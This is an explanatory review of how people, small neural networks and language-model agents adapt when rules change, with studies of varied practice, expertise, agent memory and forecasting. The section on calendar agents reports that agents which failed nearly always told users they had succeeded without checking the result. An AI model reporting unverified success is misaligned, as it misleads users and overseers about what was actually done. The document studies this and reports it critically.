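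However, when the corpus showed a timely switch in at most 1 in 232 decisions after two failures, none of 90 training runs learned it. Reinforcement learning reduced the small probability that the models had given the hammer by a quarter to a half. Where the switch was somewhat more common, a run usually learned it for all nine tested rules or for none. Of 210 runs across all levels of rarity, 138 learned it for no rules, 53 for all nine and 19 for some. In one run, the probability of switching rose by 93 percentage points for a rule on which the model had never tried the hammer during reinforcement learning. The model had apparently learned something general, such as trying the other tool when the usual one fails.

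A run was more likely to learn to switch if more of its groups were expected to contain at least one winning switch. If a single attempt has probability q of switching in time and winning, a group of N attempts has probability 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ of containing at least one such win. The sum of these probabilities over all groups is the expected number of groups with a win. A run had a 10% chance of learning to switch when this number was about 10, a 50% chance at 35 and a 90% chance at 80.

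This explains why large groups did badly. The standard budget of 102,400 attempts allows either 25,600 groups of 4 or 400 groups of 256. If 5% of problems involve a changed rule, only about 20 of the 400 large groups offer any chance to win with the hammer. With groups of 256, 1 run in 10 learned to switch, compared with 9 in 10 with groups of 4. Showing the same 400 problems eight times raised the figure for large groups from 1 in 10 to 10 in 10. With four or eight times the usual budget, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that had appeared in 1 in 232 decisions. Reinforcement learning could therefore add a behaviour that the corpus had made very rare, but only after enough practice for the behaviour to succeed by chance a few dozen times.

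The figure of 35 is specific to this game and training recipe. A lower learning rate, for example, doubled or tripled it. The models were also tiny, with at most 85 million weights. A preliminary test used OLMo-3-7B, a language model with ordinary training. Its final version switched after a single failure 95% of the time for weakly familiar rules and 74% for strongly familiar ones, although it was told that even the right tool fails about a fifth of the time. It made too many invalid moves for the researchers to try reinforcement learning on it.

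### Varied practice in people

People also seem to generalise better after varied training. *How variability shapes learning and generalization* (Raviv, Lupyan and Green, 2022) reviews more than 150 studies of language, movement, vision, face recognition and education, according to the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *The role of variability* (2022). It concludes that variety usually makes early learning harder and later performance more general and robust. Anyone who compares two training programmes after the first few sessions may therefore pick the wrong one.

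Varied training does not reliably help in every field, and several studies of movement have found no benefit. In *Contextual Interference Effect Is Independent of Retroactive Inhibition*, people practised hand movements against forces of either one strength or several strengths in random order. The varied group did no better in absolute terms on the final tests. The researchers suspect that the forces differed too much, since an earlier study with less variation had found a benefit. *Applying different levels of practice variability for motor learning: More is not better* compared constant practice at throwing with low, medium and high variety. In *The effect of enhanced variability after performance stabilization through constant practice*, variety did not improve performance significantly more than constant practice, whether it came at the start or after a period of constant practice.

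Varied practice may help without teaching anything general. Suppose one person practises throwing 2, 4 and 6 metres, another practises only 4, and both are then tested at 7. The first has practised a throw only a metre short of the new one, and could do better just by remembering it. Gorman and Goldstone (2022), in *An instance-based model account of the benefits of varied practice*, point out that much of the research neglects such differences in how closely practice resembles the test. If these differences are the main reason varied practice helps, it prepares people for a changed environment only to the extent that the new conditions resemble something they have already practised.

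Ram, Grinfeld and Liberman (2024), in *Anticipated variability increases generalization of predictive learning*, found that learners also generalised more broadly when they expected later cases to vary more. Instructions alone could produce this effect, and so could telling people that they would use what they had learned in the more distant future.

### Routine and adaptive experts

*Two Courses of Expertise* (Hatano and Inagaki, 1984) applies a similar idea to skills that take years to learn. Routine experts carry out a procedure quickly and accurately, which is all they need while conditions stay the same. Adaptive experts also understand why the procedure works, so they can alter it when conditions change.

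Hatano and Inagaki think that variation in the work helps to produce adaptive experts. Farmers face different weather every year, so they have to modify their methods and can see what the changes do. Someone who follows instructions to grow flowers in an automatically heated greenhouse never has to change anything, and may grow them for years without learning what flowers need. Variation gives people an opportunity to learn, but they must also have some idea of how the thing works, or they won't know what to look for, and they must be willing to experiment. Hatano and Inagaki suggest that people experiment more when little depends on the result and when those around them value understanding more than speed. In one of their studies, students who expected their translation to be evaluated looked up more words and took longer, but drew fewer of the inferences that the text required.

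The distinction between routine and adaptive expertise could explain why the most experienced tax practitioners were rigid while the strongest chess players were flexible, but nobody classified those experts that way. Hatano and Inagaki call the evidence "scanty" and their explanations speculative. Their firmest findings concern routine expertise. For instance, expert abacus users could repeat 15 digits forwards or backwards but had ordinary memories for letters and fruit names.

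### What variety costs

Training on varied environments prepares a learner mainly for changes like those it has already met. The networks that learned one schedule of changes did worse on another, and the language agents that trained on three simulations together never met a case where following the usual sequence of steps was a mistake.

A fixed rule also leaves out information that is useful in only some environments. The lender who trains on many towns and then works only in towns with sound employers is right 80% of the time, but she could have been right 95% of the time.

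A learner trained to adjust avoids that loss but can come to expect change where there is little. Suppose a player learned the text game when the rule changed in 30% of games, then moves to a world where it changes in 5%. The key fails once, and one attempt remains. The player should use the hammer based on the old 30% rate, but the hammer now wins only 21% of the time, while the key wins 63%. If the rule never changes, the hammer never wins and the key still wins 80% of the time.

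*Reconciling Shared versus Context-Specific Information in a Neural Network Model* (2023) found a similar trade-off in a network with a built-in expectation that the current context will continue. Weakening this expectation improved the network's results when contexts alternated unpredictably in training and worsened them when each context came in a long block. The best setting depends on how often the environment changes, so training on many environments gives no advantage unless the training mix roughly reflects that frequency.

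### People and networks on the same schedule

Most studies of varied training test either people or algorithms, not both. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026), in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, gave the same kinds of training schedule to 530 people and to small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. On each trial, the learner saw a ring of seven pictures and seven digits, with a copy of one of the pictures in the centre. The correct answer was always the digit three steps clockwise from that picture in the ring. Learners could discover this rule or memorise which digit went with which picture.

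Some groups saw a new central picture on every trial. At the other extreme, one picture appeared on 139 of 150 trials. By the end of training, people were right about 86% of the time on average, with no detectable difference between the picture schedules. Two later tests separated the groups completely. One used new pictures, so people had to apply the rule. The other used old pictures without the information in the ring, so people had to rely on memory. Guessing would score 10%.

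| Learners and training | New pictures | Old pictures from memory |
|---|---|---|
| People, varied | 86% | 7% |
| People, repetitive | 17% | 97% |
| Transformers, varied | nearly 100% | about 10% |
| Transformers, repetitive | about 10% | nearly 100% |

In a third test, a picture from training appeared in the ring with a new digit three steps after it. People and transformers with repetitive training tended to give the digit they had memorised, while those with varied training read the new one from the ring. The new pairing resembles a change in P(y|x), but neither people nor transformers received feedback during the test, so it did not measure how quickly either would have recovered.

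When trained on an even mixture of new and repeated pictures, 17 of 50 people and 31 of 50 transformers learned both the rule and the individual answers. On average, people scored 66% on new pictures and 57% from memory, lower than the specialised groups in the table. People who had the varied trials before the repetitive ones did better on new pictures than people trained in the reverse order, and remembered old pictures equally well. In either order, transformers forgot the method they had learned first. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield are unsure whether early variety would also help in other tasks.

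Other experiments have trained people and networks on tasks in the same order. *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* found that people learned two tasks better in separate blocks, while a standard network learned them better when they were mixed. According to *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* (2024), people tend to do better with blocks when a simple rule governs the task and with mixing when none does. Its explanation is that blocks help a learner that infers a rule from recent cases, while mixing helps one that learns gradually through changes to its weights.

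The experiment with the ring of pictures comes closest to testing people and algorithms on matched fixed and varied schedules, but its rule never changed during training. The amount of practice also differed, with people getting 120 to 150 trials and each transformer getting 5,000 updates on 128 examples each, or 640,000 examples in all.

A full test would randomly assign people and models to practise under one regime or several, with the same cases in the same order. It would then change the rule without warning and keep supplying outcomes, so that researchers could measure how far performance drops and how long it takes to recover. Some of the changes should resemble those that the varied group practised with, and others should not. A control group should see no change, to show whether people and models react when nothing has changed. For the reason Gorman and Goldstone give, the test cases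 should also be equally similar to what each group had practised. Since people bring a lifetime of varied experience to any laboratory task, the models should include some with broad earlier training and some that start from nothing. Even this test could cover only a few hours of practice, because, as Hatano and Inagaki note, nobody can randomly assign people to the thousands of hours it takes to become a top expert.

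## How language-model agents adjust while their weights stay fixed

The digit-predicting networks trained on changing sequences could adjust to a new sequence through memory alone. Language models can do something similar through in-context learning, which means adjusting to information in their input, or context, while their weights stay fixed.

Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, survey research on agents that learn from the results of their actions in this way. They describe such an agent by the probability it gives to each possible action:

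P(action | latest observation, context), with the weights fixed

Because the weights are fixed, if the agent acts differently in the same situation, the difference must come from the context, apart from random variation. The context may include earlier actions and their results, rewards, demonstrations, feedback, and notes retrieved from memory. Context space is limited, so the software around the model has to select or shorten this material before each decision. A lending assistant's context might contain the bank's rules, the last 50 loans with their outcomes, and a note the assistant wrote a month ago.

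While the environment stays the same, a longer record gives the agent more evidence about its rules. After a change, part of the record describes rules that no longer hold, but those old cases remain in the input and affect the answer along with the new ones. As Run and Ding point out, old material becomes useful again if the old rules return, so deleting all of it isn't a general solution.

### Giving old examples less weight

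A transformer combines information from different parts of its input through a mechanism called attention. In a simple version, linear attention, the model keeps a running sum of all the examples so far. An example's effect on the prediction for a new case therefore depends on how its cues relate to those of the new case, regardless of the example's age.

Qin, Jiang and Zhu (2026), in *Learning to Adapt*, analyse a gated version, which shrinks the running sum a little before adding each example:

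new sum = λ × old sum + latest example

The number λ is a forgetting factor between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, every example counts in full, as in ordinary linear attention. At λ = 0.9, an example from ten steps earlier counts about 35% as much as the latest one.

Suppose the context contains 100 months with 10 defaults per thousand loans, followed by 10 months with 20. A weighted average of all 110 months gives a forecast of 10.9 if the weights are equal, and 16.5 if each month counts 0.9 times as much as the month after it (λ = 0.9). The second weighting is the delta rule with a learning rate of 0.1, except that the model applies it to the months in its context instead of updating a stored estimate. Like the delta rule, it follows noise more closely than equal weighting does in stable periods.

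Qin and colleagues trained a one-layer model on sequences in which the relation between cues and outcome drifts. At each step, the relation keeps a share γ of its previous value, and a random amount is added. Their analysis suggests that the error is lowest at some λ below 1, and in two simplified cases the best λ equals γ. Simulations supported the general pattern. Qin and colleagues also found that stacking several layers reduced the error, which they suggest is because the layers can track change at different speeds.

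The proofs cover a single layer with one fixed λ, so it discounts old evidence at the same rate after an abrupt change as in a stable period. The original form of gated attention can set a separate λ for each part of the input. The researchers also tested GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with each kind of attention, and the gated version was better at using examples to classify sentences by sentiment. But the relation between a sentence and its sentiment doesn't change in that test, so it provides little evidence about adapting to change.

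Discounting old evidence also requires newer evidence to give more weight to. If an agent has used a tool successfully once, and its context doesn't show how the tool works now, the agent has to check.

### How to tell whether an agent has adapted

Run and Ding argue that average reward and success on unfamiliar tasks are not enough to show that an agent adapts. They ask researchers to also report the agent's performance over its whole period of use, its recovery after each change, its dynamic regret, and how much outdated context affects its decisions. They also want tests that vary how often the environment changes and how easily the agent can observe a change.

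*Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of outdated context by giving the same task to agents with current experience, outdated experience and none. The agents work with software tools that change without notice.

The test environment consists of a calendar, a task list and a mail client, each in two versions that differ in one detail. In one version of the calendar, the field for participants is called "attendees", and in the other it is called "guests". Other changes reverse a priority scale or renumber the days of the week. If an agent makes an outdated request, the service returns the same acknowledgement as for a correct one. The calendar may then store the event without participants, which the agent can discover only by reading the event back.

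The set-up is artificial, but real software has similar traps. Xu and colleagues found that priority 1 is the highest in some interfaces to Todoist, a to-do application, and the lowest in others. They also cite a study in which four of five commercial services ignored an unknown field without reporting an error.

Each experienced agent first completed a task of the same kind as the final one. The researchers discarded failed attempts, so the agent's record showed a method that had worked. The agent then did the final task on either the same version (valid experience) or the other one (outdated experience). A third group of agents went straight to the final task. All agents could search the current documentation and read back stored results at any time. The researchers ran 12,624 episodes and excluded 136 of them, mostly because the agent never completed the earlier task.

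The six models were DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Inkling, MiniMax-M3, Muse-Glimmer-30B and Qwen3.8-Flash. The team did not test flagship models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. The table shows how often agents completed the final task.

| Documentation and type of change | No experience | Valid experience | Outdated experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete: gives a number's range but not its meaning | 63% | 100% | 23% |
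| Complete: a field or value changes, and only the documentation shows it | 100% | 100% | 26% |
| Complete: a field or value changes, and the tool's definition also shows it | 100% | 100% | 49% |
| Complete: a number changes its meaning | 88% | 100% | 42% |

When the documentation was incomplete, agents without experience often guessed, so their success depended on the version. They always succeeded when January was month 1, but only 40% of the time when it was month 0. Agents with outdated experience always used the old meaning in their first request, so they succeeded only by correcting it afterwards.

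In all four rows, outdated experience was worse than no experience. Most studies of human experts could not show such harm because they had no comparable group without the experience.

### Why the agents didn't notice

Experienced agents rarely consulted the documentation. Among agents without experience, all searched it before their first request when only the documentation listed the fields, and 70% did when a number changed its meaning and the documentation was complete. No more than 6% of experienced agents searched it in any of these conditions, whether their experience was valid or outdated.

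This might be sensible if a change is unlikely and a search takes effort. But saving that effort cannot explain why agents used the old field when the tool's definition, already in their context, listed the new one. One GLM-5.3-Flash agent noticed that the field it had used before was missing from the definition, but used it again because the tool had accepted it last time.

Reading back the stored result accounted for most of the difference between success and failure. With complete documentation and definitions that listed the current fields, 94 of the 97 agents that made an outdated request and then read back the result succeeded. Of the 184 that made an outdated request without reading back the result, 183 failed. The models differed greatly in how often they read back the result. Both pairs of columns in the table are for agents with outdated experience.

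| Model | Success, complete documentation | Read back result | Success, incomplete documentation | Read back result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 100% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 70% | 53% | 40% | 55% |
| Inkling | 38% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 35% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 25% | 23% | 2% | 20% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 5% | 0% | 1% | 1% |

The 23% average with incomplete documentation therefore comes almost entirely from two models. Qwen3.8-Flash usually made the outdated request too, but it always checked the result. It is unclear whether stronger models would do the same, and the average for these six models is a poor basis for predicting this.

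Agents that failed nearly always told the user that they had succeeded, in 347 of 348 failures with complete documentation and 405 of 438 with incomplete documentation. The agents had not invented these successes, since the service had acknowledged their requests, but they had not verified them either. The user is still told that a meeting has been arranged when nobody has been invited.

### More experience and other forms of memory

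Agents often work from saved notes instead of a full conversation, so Xu and colleagues also varied how the experience was stored. They designed these tasks to require information from the agent's earlier work, such as who was on the user's review panel, and agents without it succeeded at most 10% of the time.

| Where the experience was stored | Valid | Outdated |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier conversation | 100% | 47% |
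| Note written by the agent | 99% | 72% |
| Passages retrieved from that note | 96% | 76% |
| Reusable script and note | 91% | 61% |

Agents almost always remembered the right people but often entered them in the old way. Notes hurt performance less than full conversations did, and agents that worked from notes searched the documentation more often. Xu and colleagues did not test why, but notes may leave out some of the exact wording of the old request, which would give the agent less to copy.

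Agents did worse as they accumulated outdated experience. Their success rate fell from 46% after one earlier task to 33% after three and 26% after ten, while searches of the documentation fell from 4% to none. Ten successes in a row give an agent some reason to expect an eleventh, but that could explain only part of the fall, because most of the changes to the tool were visible in its definition.

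### Which remedies worked, and what they cost

The researchers then tried giving agents with outdated experience extra information or instructions. The number of model calls, or requests to the language model, is a rough measure of cost. Agents with valid experience needed about three calls per task.

| Addition | Success, complete documentation | Calls | Success, incomplete documentation | Calls |
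|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 4.0 | 23% | 4.8 |
| Version number and notice of an update | 50% | 3.9 | not tested | |
| Standing instruction to read the documentation | 29% | 4.0 | not tested | |
| Same instruction beside the request | 99% | 3.7 | 25% | 5.1 |
| Documentation itself beside the request | 99% | 2.9 | not tested | |
| Instruction to check the result and correct it | 91% | 6.5 | 69% | 10.6 |

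Telling agents that the service had changed barely helped. The standing instruction, which appeared once at the start of the conversation, made the results worse. 98% of agents followed it in the earlier task, but only 4% in the final task. They probably thought they had already carried it out, and they now also had the old documentation in their context to copy from.

Placing the same instruction next to the request made every agent search. Searching solved the problem when the documentation contained the answer, but achieved almost nothing when it didn't. When nothing had changed, the instruction made agents with valid experience use 3.6 calls instead of 2.9 and process 40% more input.

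Checking the result was the only tested remedy that helped much in both conditions, but it took more than twice as many calls as agents with valid experience needed. When documentation was incomplete, it still left almost a third of tasks undone. Having the service return the stored record after every request takes fewer calls. In a separate run with complete documentation, this raised success from 45% to 79% and needed 4.6 calls. Xu and colleagues did not test the most obvious repair, having the service reject fields it doesn't recognise.

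Agents also copied good habits from their context. When the researchers wrote the history of the earlier task themselves and included a step that checked the result, 84% of agents checked their own result in the final task, and 88% succeeded. Without that step in the history, 58% succeeded. Studies that give agents tidy histories may therefore miss most of the problem. Developers could use this tendency to copy by making sure that the earlier work in an agent's context includes checks.

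Xu and colleagues registered most of their predictions in advance, but not those for incomplete documentation. Their agents ran in a minimal program, and the experiments involved one isolated change and at most ten earlier tasks. Each episode ended with the first task after the change, so the experiments could not measure recovery over later tasks.

### Recovery over many tasks

In *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2026) followed agents for longer. Their benchmark has 352 tasks in 18 simulated applications, such as railway ticketing and backup management. Agents do 16 to 32 tasks in a row in each application. Each application changes one to three times without notice, and there are 26 changes in all. A change makes part of what the agent has learned wrong but leaves the rest valid. For instance, a delivery folder may move while the delivery policy stays the same.

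Twenty models worked through every sequence twice, once keeping their notes and history and once losing them after each task. Limits on the number of resource-intensive operations prevented them from rediscovering everything each time. The table gives scores out of 100 for six of the models. The last column shows what share of the required corrections was in the agent's notes after the first task affected by a change.

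| Model | Without experience | With experience | First task after a change | Corrections recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 25.9 | 81.1 | 50.4 | 37.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25.9 | 77.5 | 42.1 | 29.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.9 | 75.0 | 46.8 | 33.3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 22.4 | 73.4 | 42.4 | 32.1 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 5.6 | 34.5 | 26.2 | 11.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1 | 15.0 | 12.4 | 12.9 |

Experience helped every model, and most of them a great deal. Even on the first task after a change, all 20 models scored higher with experience than they averaged without it, although the two figures cover different sets of tasks. The calendar results seem to conflict with this because the change there invalidated the detail that the final task depended on. Here, much of what the agent knew was still true, and an agent without experience had to find all of it on a limited budget.

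How far agents recovered depended on what had changed. When resources were moved or renamed, the advantage from experience fell by 36 points at the first affected task but was almost fully restored by the fourth. When the change affected which tools could complete an operation, the advantage fell by about the same amount at first but was still almost 9 points below its old level at the fourth task. The two groups involve different applications, so the type of change may not fully explain the difference.

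Agents were better at keeping valid notes than at correcting outdated ones. Huang and colleagues examined 487 cases in which, before the change, an agent's notes were right about both something that would change and something that would not. The notes contained 21% of the new information after the first affected task and 65% after the fourth, while retaining about 90% of what was still valid. Some of the delay was unavoidable, because an agent cannot record a new rule until a task gives it evidence of that rule.

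Agents averaged 10.7 rounds of tool use per task before a change and 12.7 on the first task it affected. This extra activity didn't always lead to more revision, as GPT-5.5 used more rounds but made slightly fewer attempts to update its notes.

Fixed programs scored the tasks, but GPT-6 Astra graded the notes, including its own. Its rank on note quality is therefore less reliable than its rank on tasks.

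### Rules that evidence can overturn

Many agents save what worked without saving what would show that it had stopped working. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBelief*, developed a system that stores each piece of knowledge in a form that can fail a test:

if condition C holds and the agent does A, then Y will happen

The system adjusts without changing its language model's weights. It compares each result with the prediction it made beforehand. When the two differ, or when it lacks knowledge that matters for the next decision, it proposes one or more hypotheses. It uses a hypothesis as a rule for ordinary actions only after evidence from separate occasions supports it; the event that suggested the hypothesis is not enough. If a rule later fails, the system first narrows it to the situations where evidence still supports it. If too little support remains, the system stops using the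 rule, though later evidence can restore it. The system retires a rule permanently only when repeated failures leave the rule with no support.

The researchers tested recovery in a simple grid game with a locked door, three keys and a box in the far room. For 20 episodes only the blue key opened the door, and for the next 20 only the green one did. The red key matched the door's colour but never worked. Two of the three versions of the game had further hidden rules. The table compares the system with a matched version whose learned rules could not affect its actions. Both used Claude Haiku 4.5, and each figure is the success rate over 60 episodes.

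| Version of the game | Without learned rules, before switch | After | EvoBelief, before switch | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box lifts only if the door is shut and hands are empty | 0% | 0% | 62% | 95% |
| Unlocked door needs a second action with empty hands | 2% | 0% | 78% | 82% |
| Easier control | 48% | 50% | 83% | 78% |

The figures before the switch include the episodes the system spent working out the rules, so the rise from 62% to 95% doesn't mean the change helped. The figures after the switch include the time needed to replace the blue-key rule with the green-key one, so recovery must have been fairly quick. The first two rows come from game layouts the researchers used during development. On new layouts, the system solved 70% of episodes, compared with 1% for the matched version.

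When the researchers prevented the system from running its own experiments, the most important rules never gained enough support, and the system did no better than it did without learned rules. This agrees with the calendar study, where agents recovered mainly by observing the results of their actions.

The game makes such tests easy, however, because a key that no longer works leaves the door visibly locked. If a calendar confirmed a request that had no useful effect, the system would detect no mismatch unless it read the event back. The game's rules also have no randomness. The researchers acknowledge that noisy environments would call for statistical tests instead of counts of supporting cases, and the system would then face the usual trade-off between reacting quickly and not reacting to chance.

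### Rigid choices in games with steady odds

Psychologists often study learning with a game of repeated choices between two options. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) gave this game to DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5, which had to choose between two planets that might contain gold. Each model played 200 runs of 100 choices in every condition, with its past choices and their results listed in the context.

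When each of the two planets had gold 25% of the time, the models tended to settle on one of them. At the least random setting, they chose the same planet at least 80% of the time in 90% to 97% of runs. DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5 switched after 3% of failures, and GPT-4.1 after 9%. When one planet had gold 75% of the time and the other 25%, the models chose the better one 95% to 98% of the time at that setting.

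The researchers fitted a delta-rule model to these choices. The estimated learning rates were low, at 0.09 to 0.22 with equal odds and 0.17 to 0.33 with unequal odds. A second parameter, the inverse temperature, measures how consistently a player picks the option it currently values more. The researchers capped it at 5, a value at which a player picks an option that seems better by half a reward 92% of the time. Nearly all the estimates were close to the cap, so the language models' choices were close to deterministic. The fit cannot show exactly how close, and the cap may also have distorted the learning rates.

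Wang, Ward and Zhang treat this rigidity as a flaw, but it hardly reduced the models' winnings. When the odds were equal, the choice of planet made no difference to expected winnings. When they were unequal, the models often found gold 73 or 74 times, while always choosing the better planet would give an average of 75. A learner should also revise its estimates less and less in a stable environment, and the odds here never changed. The study therefore cannot show whether the models would have adapted to a change, and the researchers leave that question to later work.

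### A model of human choice that sometimes never switches

In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) tested Centaur, a version of the language model Llama 3.1-70B that other researchers had trained further on people's choices in 160 experiments. For 50 choices, one option was rewarded 80% of the time and the other 20%, and then the odds swapped without warning.

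Centaur adjusted only weakly in 32 simulated runs. In some runs, it kept choosing the first option to the end, and in others it seemed to alternate almost at random. The original Llama model, which lacks Centaur's training on human choices, reversed its preference more clearly.

Yet Centaur had predicted the next choice better than Llama when it could see the previous ones. Namazova and colleagues explain how a model can predict well and still behave badly. If a player switches options once in 100 choices, a program that always predicts a repeat of the last choice is right 98 times out of 99. When the same program makes the choices itself, it never switches. Training on recorded choices rewards this shortcut, much as it rewarded language agents for continuing the usual sequence of steps. The experiment doesn't prove that Centaur relies on this shortcut.

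The reference data for this game came from a simulated learner, not from people, so the result doesn't measure how far Centaur falls short of human adaptation. A second test, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, did use human data. Players have to discover a sorting rule from feedback and find a new one when it changes. Centaur persisted with old rules much more than people did, but it also abandoned correct rules more often, so rigidity was not its only problem.

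### How far the resemblance to people goes

Xu and colleagues note that their agents' behaviour resembles the Einstellung effect, but they do not claim that people and language models share a mechanism. The behavioural resemblance is also closer in some respects than in others.

Both people and agents reuse an old method that they would have done better without. The closest human parallel is the tax practitioners, who did worse when extra help brought a familiar rule to mind. The chess experts are a weaker match because they missed a better move while their familiar solution still worked, but all found the alternative once that solution stopped working. The agents used their old method after it had stopped working, but the service's replies did not show that it had.

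The agents also failed to check in a different way from the chess players. The chess players looked for a shorter win, but their attention stayed on the solution they knew, even when they were asked for the shortest one. The agents mostly didn't look at all. Adding a sentence beside the request was enough to make them search, and they succeeded if the documentation had the answer.

Comparing how well people and agents notice failure is harder. In the experiment with three digits and four buttons, people learned after every press whether they had won, and they recovered within about 30 trials. The calendar agents received the same acknowledgement whether or not the request had worked. A person who received that message might also report that the meeting was arranged, but Xu and colleagues did not give the task to people.

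The condition in which the service returned the stored record after each request is a better test of whether agents notice a problem. In 59 of the 77 remaining failures, the agent had the wrong record in its context and made no further attempt to correct it.

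## Forecasts and decisions by people and algorithms after a change

Forecasting researchers have directly compared people and algorithms in several studies where the environment changed. How much can be learned about judgement from these studies depends on what information the people and the algorithms each had.

### What makes a comparison fair

To compare human and algorithmic forecasts fairly after a change, researchers should give both the same information and feedback. If a loan officer and a formula forecast defaults in a town whose largest employer is in trouble, and only the officer has heard about the layoffs, her better forecast shows that the news was useful. It doesn't show that she would make better use of the same evidence. Feedback matters because an officer who hears about missed payments within a week will adapt sooner than a formula that receives outcomes a year late. Researchers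 should also let the algorithm update, since a frozen formula is easy to beat for someone who has seen the new cases.

A bank can still learn from a comparison that breaks these conditions. It may employ the officer because she hears news, such as layoffs, that the formula can't use. But her advantage may disappear once someone adds layoffs to the formula's cues.

### When both sides see only the figures

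O'Connor, Remus and Griggs (1993) tested the common suggestion that judgement does better than a statistical model once circumstances change so much that the model no longer applies. They used ten series of numbers, covering five kinds of discontinuity at two levels of noise, with no background information that would give people private knowledge to draw on. People did significantly worse than simple statistical models. They were behind both in the stretch that contained the discontinuity and in the stable stretch that followed.

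People seemed to change their forecasts in response to random fluctuations, especially when the series was very noisy. System neglect predicts this sort of overreaction, which makes forecasts less accurate. In a stable series, a forecaster who repeats the latest figure has a typical error (the square root of the average squared error) about 41% larger than one who forecasts the true average, because the latest figure is as noisy as the one being forecast. A delta rule with a learning rate of 0.2 has a typical error only about 5% larger.

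The people in this experiment also did worse around the discontinuity, even though overreacting should help after a real change, as it helped the judge who always forecast the previous month's defaults. So any speed they gained there did not make up for their other errors.

Sanders and Ritzman (1991), however, found in *On Knowing When to Switch from Quantitative to Judgemental Forecasts* that expert judgement was better than quantitative methods at estimating when a temporary change would begin, how large it would be and how long it would last. The quantitative methods were better while the pattern stayed constant. The study used a sample of real business series.

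The two studies may disagree because experts can know things about a real business that its past figures don't contain. For example, a manager may know when a strike will start, which can seldom be predicted from past sales. The studies also covered different kinds of change, since a discontinuity, unlike a temporary disturbance, may permanently shift the level of the series.

Sanders and Ritzman also tested a simple rule for switching from the quantitative forecast to the expert's, and it significantly reduced error. To see why such a rule can help, suppose a formula misses by 4 in a quiet month and by 20 in a disturbed one, while an expert misses by 6 and 10. Over a year with ten quiet months and two disturbed ones, each has a total error of 80. Using the formula in quiet months and the expert in disturbed ones reduces the total to 60. A needless switch adds 2 to the error and a missed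 one adds 10, so switching reduces the expected error whenever the chance of a disturbance is above one in six. That chance is hard to estimate, and people who see patterns in noise will often estimate it too high.

### The broken-leg case

Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book began the comparison of clinicians with statistical rules, gave the standard example of information that a formula leaves out. A formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but then someone learns that he has just broken his leg. Anyone sensible would now ignore the formula, which has no weight for broken legs because they are too rare to appear in its data.

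The example works because the new fact is reliable and almost decides the outcome. Suppose the formula gives a 90% chance that the professor will go, or odds of 9 to 1. If a newly broken leg is 100 times as common among people who stay at home as among people who go out, learning that he has one lowers the odds to 9 to 100, a chance of about 8%. If instead he merely looks tired, and tiredness is twice as common among people who stay at home, the odds fall only to 4.5 to 1. He still has an 82% chance of going, so someone who overrides the formula because he looks tired will usually be wrong.

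People can have good reason to override a formula when they know in advance that the environment will change. For example, a lender who reads in December that a cap on interest rates starts in January has good reason to override a formula fitted to the years before the cap. She has much less reason to override it because defaults rose last month.

### Managers who adjust a forecast

Companies provide extensive evidence on how well people tell these situations apart. For *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (2007), Fildes and Goodwin collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies based in Britain: a retailer, a food company, a drug company and a maker of cleaning products. At each company, software forecast demand, and staff could then change the forecast.

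These people could see the software's forecast and might also have information it lacked, such as news of a coming promotion or price cut. Comparing the adjusted and unadjusted forecasts therefore measures what judgement adds to an algorithm, not which of them is better alone. Most adjustments were also unrelated to a lasting change in the market.

On average, staff changed 75% of the forecasts. The food company changed 91%, while the retailer, which made over 26,000 forecasts a week, changed about 8%. In the three companies other than the retailer, the adjustments reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 percentage points. Some adjustments were very useful but many were harmful, so the overall gain was modest.

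Large adjustments tended to help, while small ones made little difference or did slight harm. Fildes and Goodwin think this is because people need a good reason, such as reliable news about an important event, before they risk a large change. If so, which seems plausible, the benefit comes from the reason behind the adjustment, and a manager who doubled all her small adjustments would probably do worse.

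Downward adjustments helped much more than upward ones. In the three companies, staff made more than a third of their upward adjustments to forecasts that were already too high. Allowing only downward adjustments would have raised the improvement from 3.6 points to over 20. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, which the sales and marketing departments encourage.

Part of this difference could come from measuring errors as percentages of actual sales. If the software forecasts 100 and sales are 50, a downward adjustment to 50 removes an error of 100%. If sales are 200, an upward adjustment to 200 removes an error of only 50%. But the measure can't explain why so many upward adjustments went in the wrong direction, because that doesn't depend on how the error is measured.

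Petropoulos, Fildes and Goodwin, in *Do ‘big losses’ in judgmental adjustments to statistical forecasts affect experts’ behaviour?*, offer a measure that avoids percentages of sales:

β = (adjusted forecast − statistical forecast)/(actual sales − statistical forecast)

A perfect adjustment has a β of 1. The adjusted error is |1 − β| times the original error, so an adjustment reduces the error if β is between 0 and 2. In an example from Fildes and Goodwin, the software forecasts 600 units, a manager raises this to 650, and the company sells 580. The manager added 50 units when the forecast needed to fall by 20, so β is 50/(−20) = −2.5, and the error grows from 20 units to 70. Petropoulos and colleagues call an adjustment a "big loss" if β is below −1 or above 3, which means that the error more than doubles.

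They also list four reasons why managers adjust forecasts. Only one, the expected effect of a special event, resembles a broken leg. Managers also adjust to match targets set by their superiors, to feel that a forecast is their own, and because they mistake noise for a signal.

At the retailer, upward adjustments raised the average error from 32% to 65%. But its staff were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, an amount deliberately set above the most likely demand. Human and algorithmic forecasts can be compared fairly only if both are forecasts of the same thing.

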